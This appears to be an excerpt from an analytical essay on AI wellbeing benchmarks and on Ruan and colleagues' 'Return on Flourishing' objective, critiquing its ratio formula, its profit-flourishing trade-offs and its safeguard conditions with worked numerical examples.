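MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* presents its results as an "AI Nutrition Label", with an overall grade above 14 separate grades for behaviors such as avoiding flattery and promoting creativity. The UN's experts wanted the same combination of headline index and dashboard for countries. Someone choosing an AI tutor for a child can look at the grade for learning instead of the overall grade.

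Laukkonen and colleagues (2026) call for "positive alignment", which Ruan and colleagues describe as designing AI not only to prevent harm but also to support human and ecological flourishing in ways that users direct. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing* describes a three-year, $3.6 million project on designing AI for long-term wellbeing instead of short-term satisfaction.

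### Return on Flourishing

Ruan and colleagues go furthest towards using wellbeing as an objective. Two of them work at the Human Flourishing Program and the third at the consultancy WTW. They define flourishing, *F*, with six dimensions and weights that add up to 1:

*F* = *w*₁ × physical + *w*₂ × emotional + *w*₃ × financial + *w*₄ × relational + *w*₅ × spiritual + *w*₆ × planetary

They would measure each dimension with surveys and records that organizations already keep. They acknowledge that some of these indicators are ambiguous. For example, more people using mental health services may mean that more are ill or that more are getting help, and whoever sets an optimizer's objective has to specify which interpretation applies.

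Return on Flourishing divides the change in flourishing by the cost of achieving it:

return = (*F* afterwards − *F* before) / cost

This formula doesn't match the description in the text, which compares the result with what would have happened otherwise. If flourishing would have fallen by 0.05 without a programme but falls by only 0.02 with it, the programme has improved the result by 0.03, but the formula gives it a negative return.

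Maximizing a ratio can also favour small projects. Suppose a government with 10 million can adopt only one of two programmes. The first costs 1 million and raises *F* by 0.01, and the second costs 10 million and raises it by 0.05. The first has twice the return per unit spent, but the government should choose the second unless it can use the remaining 9 million to raise *F* by at least another 0.04.

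For AI systems, Ruan and colleagues propose a mixed objective:

objective = *α* × profit + *β* × *F*

The first term can also be engagement, efficiency or output. They expect *β* to approach 1 as advanced AI makes goods abundant, so that flourishing becomes the dominant aim. But the effect of *β* depends on how profit is scaled. If profit is measured in dollars, *F* runs from 0 to 1, and both weights are one half, then one extra dollar offsets a complete loss of flourishing.

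Putting profit on a scale from 0 to 1 helps, but not enough. If profit and flourishing have equal weight, and the six dimensions of flourishing also have equal weight, a gain of 0.05 in profit offsets a loss of 0.30 in people's relationships.

### Whether the sum and the safeguards fit together

Ruan and colleagues know that a sum allows this, and add safeguards. An organization should normally approve or expand an AI project only if it meets five conditions:

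1. Its total return on flourishing is positive.
2. No important dimension falls below an agreed threshold.
3. No group that the project substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
5. The project does at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

They want stakeholders to help set the thresholds and weights, so that the organization running the project doesn't decide alone.

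To test the conditions on the four-policy example, suppose the government currently has policy D, gives health, education and income equal weight, and sets a threshold of 0.50 for each. Policy A has the highest sum, 0.700, but fails the second condition because its income score is 0.30. Policy C meets the thresholds and has a sum of 0.683. But B and C both fail the fifth condition because A is feasible and has a higher sum. The government is left with D, although B is better than D in every dimension.

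The conditions work if the government first removes the options that break a safeguard and then compares the rest. It would choose C, as it would with hard floors and a weighted sum. Ruan and colleagues don't state this order, but it seems the most natural reading.

Even in that order, the safeguards limit the sum but don't change its trade-offs above the thresholds. If relational wellbeing starts at 0.90 and its threshold is 0.50, the second condition allows it to fall to 0.60 in exchange for the small gain in profit. The third condition might prevent this, depending on what counts as an unacceptable loss. Ruan and colleagues praise the Flourishing AI Benchmark for using a geometric mean but don't use one themselves.

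The safeguards apply when people decide whether to approve or expand a project, while the objective would guide the system all the time. The objective itself would not make a running system stop at a threshold, so designers would have to build the limits into how the system makes choices or rely on monitoring to catch a breach.

Ruan and colleagues say that Return on Flourishing is not "a ready-made universal reward function", and that maximizing it should not override rights or duties, or justify unacceptable harms. They have not calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial, yet they argue for embedding flourishing directly into the objectives of AI systems. These positions are compatible if the framework is tested before it is embedded, but their formula for the objective leaves out the limits they consider essential, namely rights, duties and the exclusion of unacceptable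 harms.

Their proposal is more convincing as a way for people to judge a project. In their hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs over 12 months, starting in some units and using the others for comparison. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The company then has to redesign the project, for example by guaranteeing retraining and involving workers in the design, and test it again before expanding it. Ruan and colleagues base this verdict on the separate results and a judgement that the losses are too large, without calculating *F* or choosing any weights.
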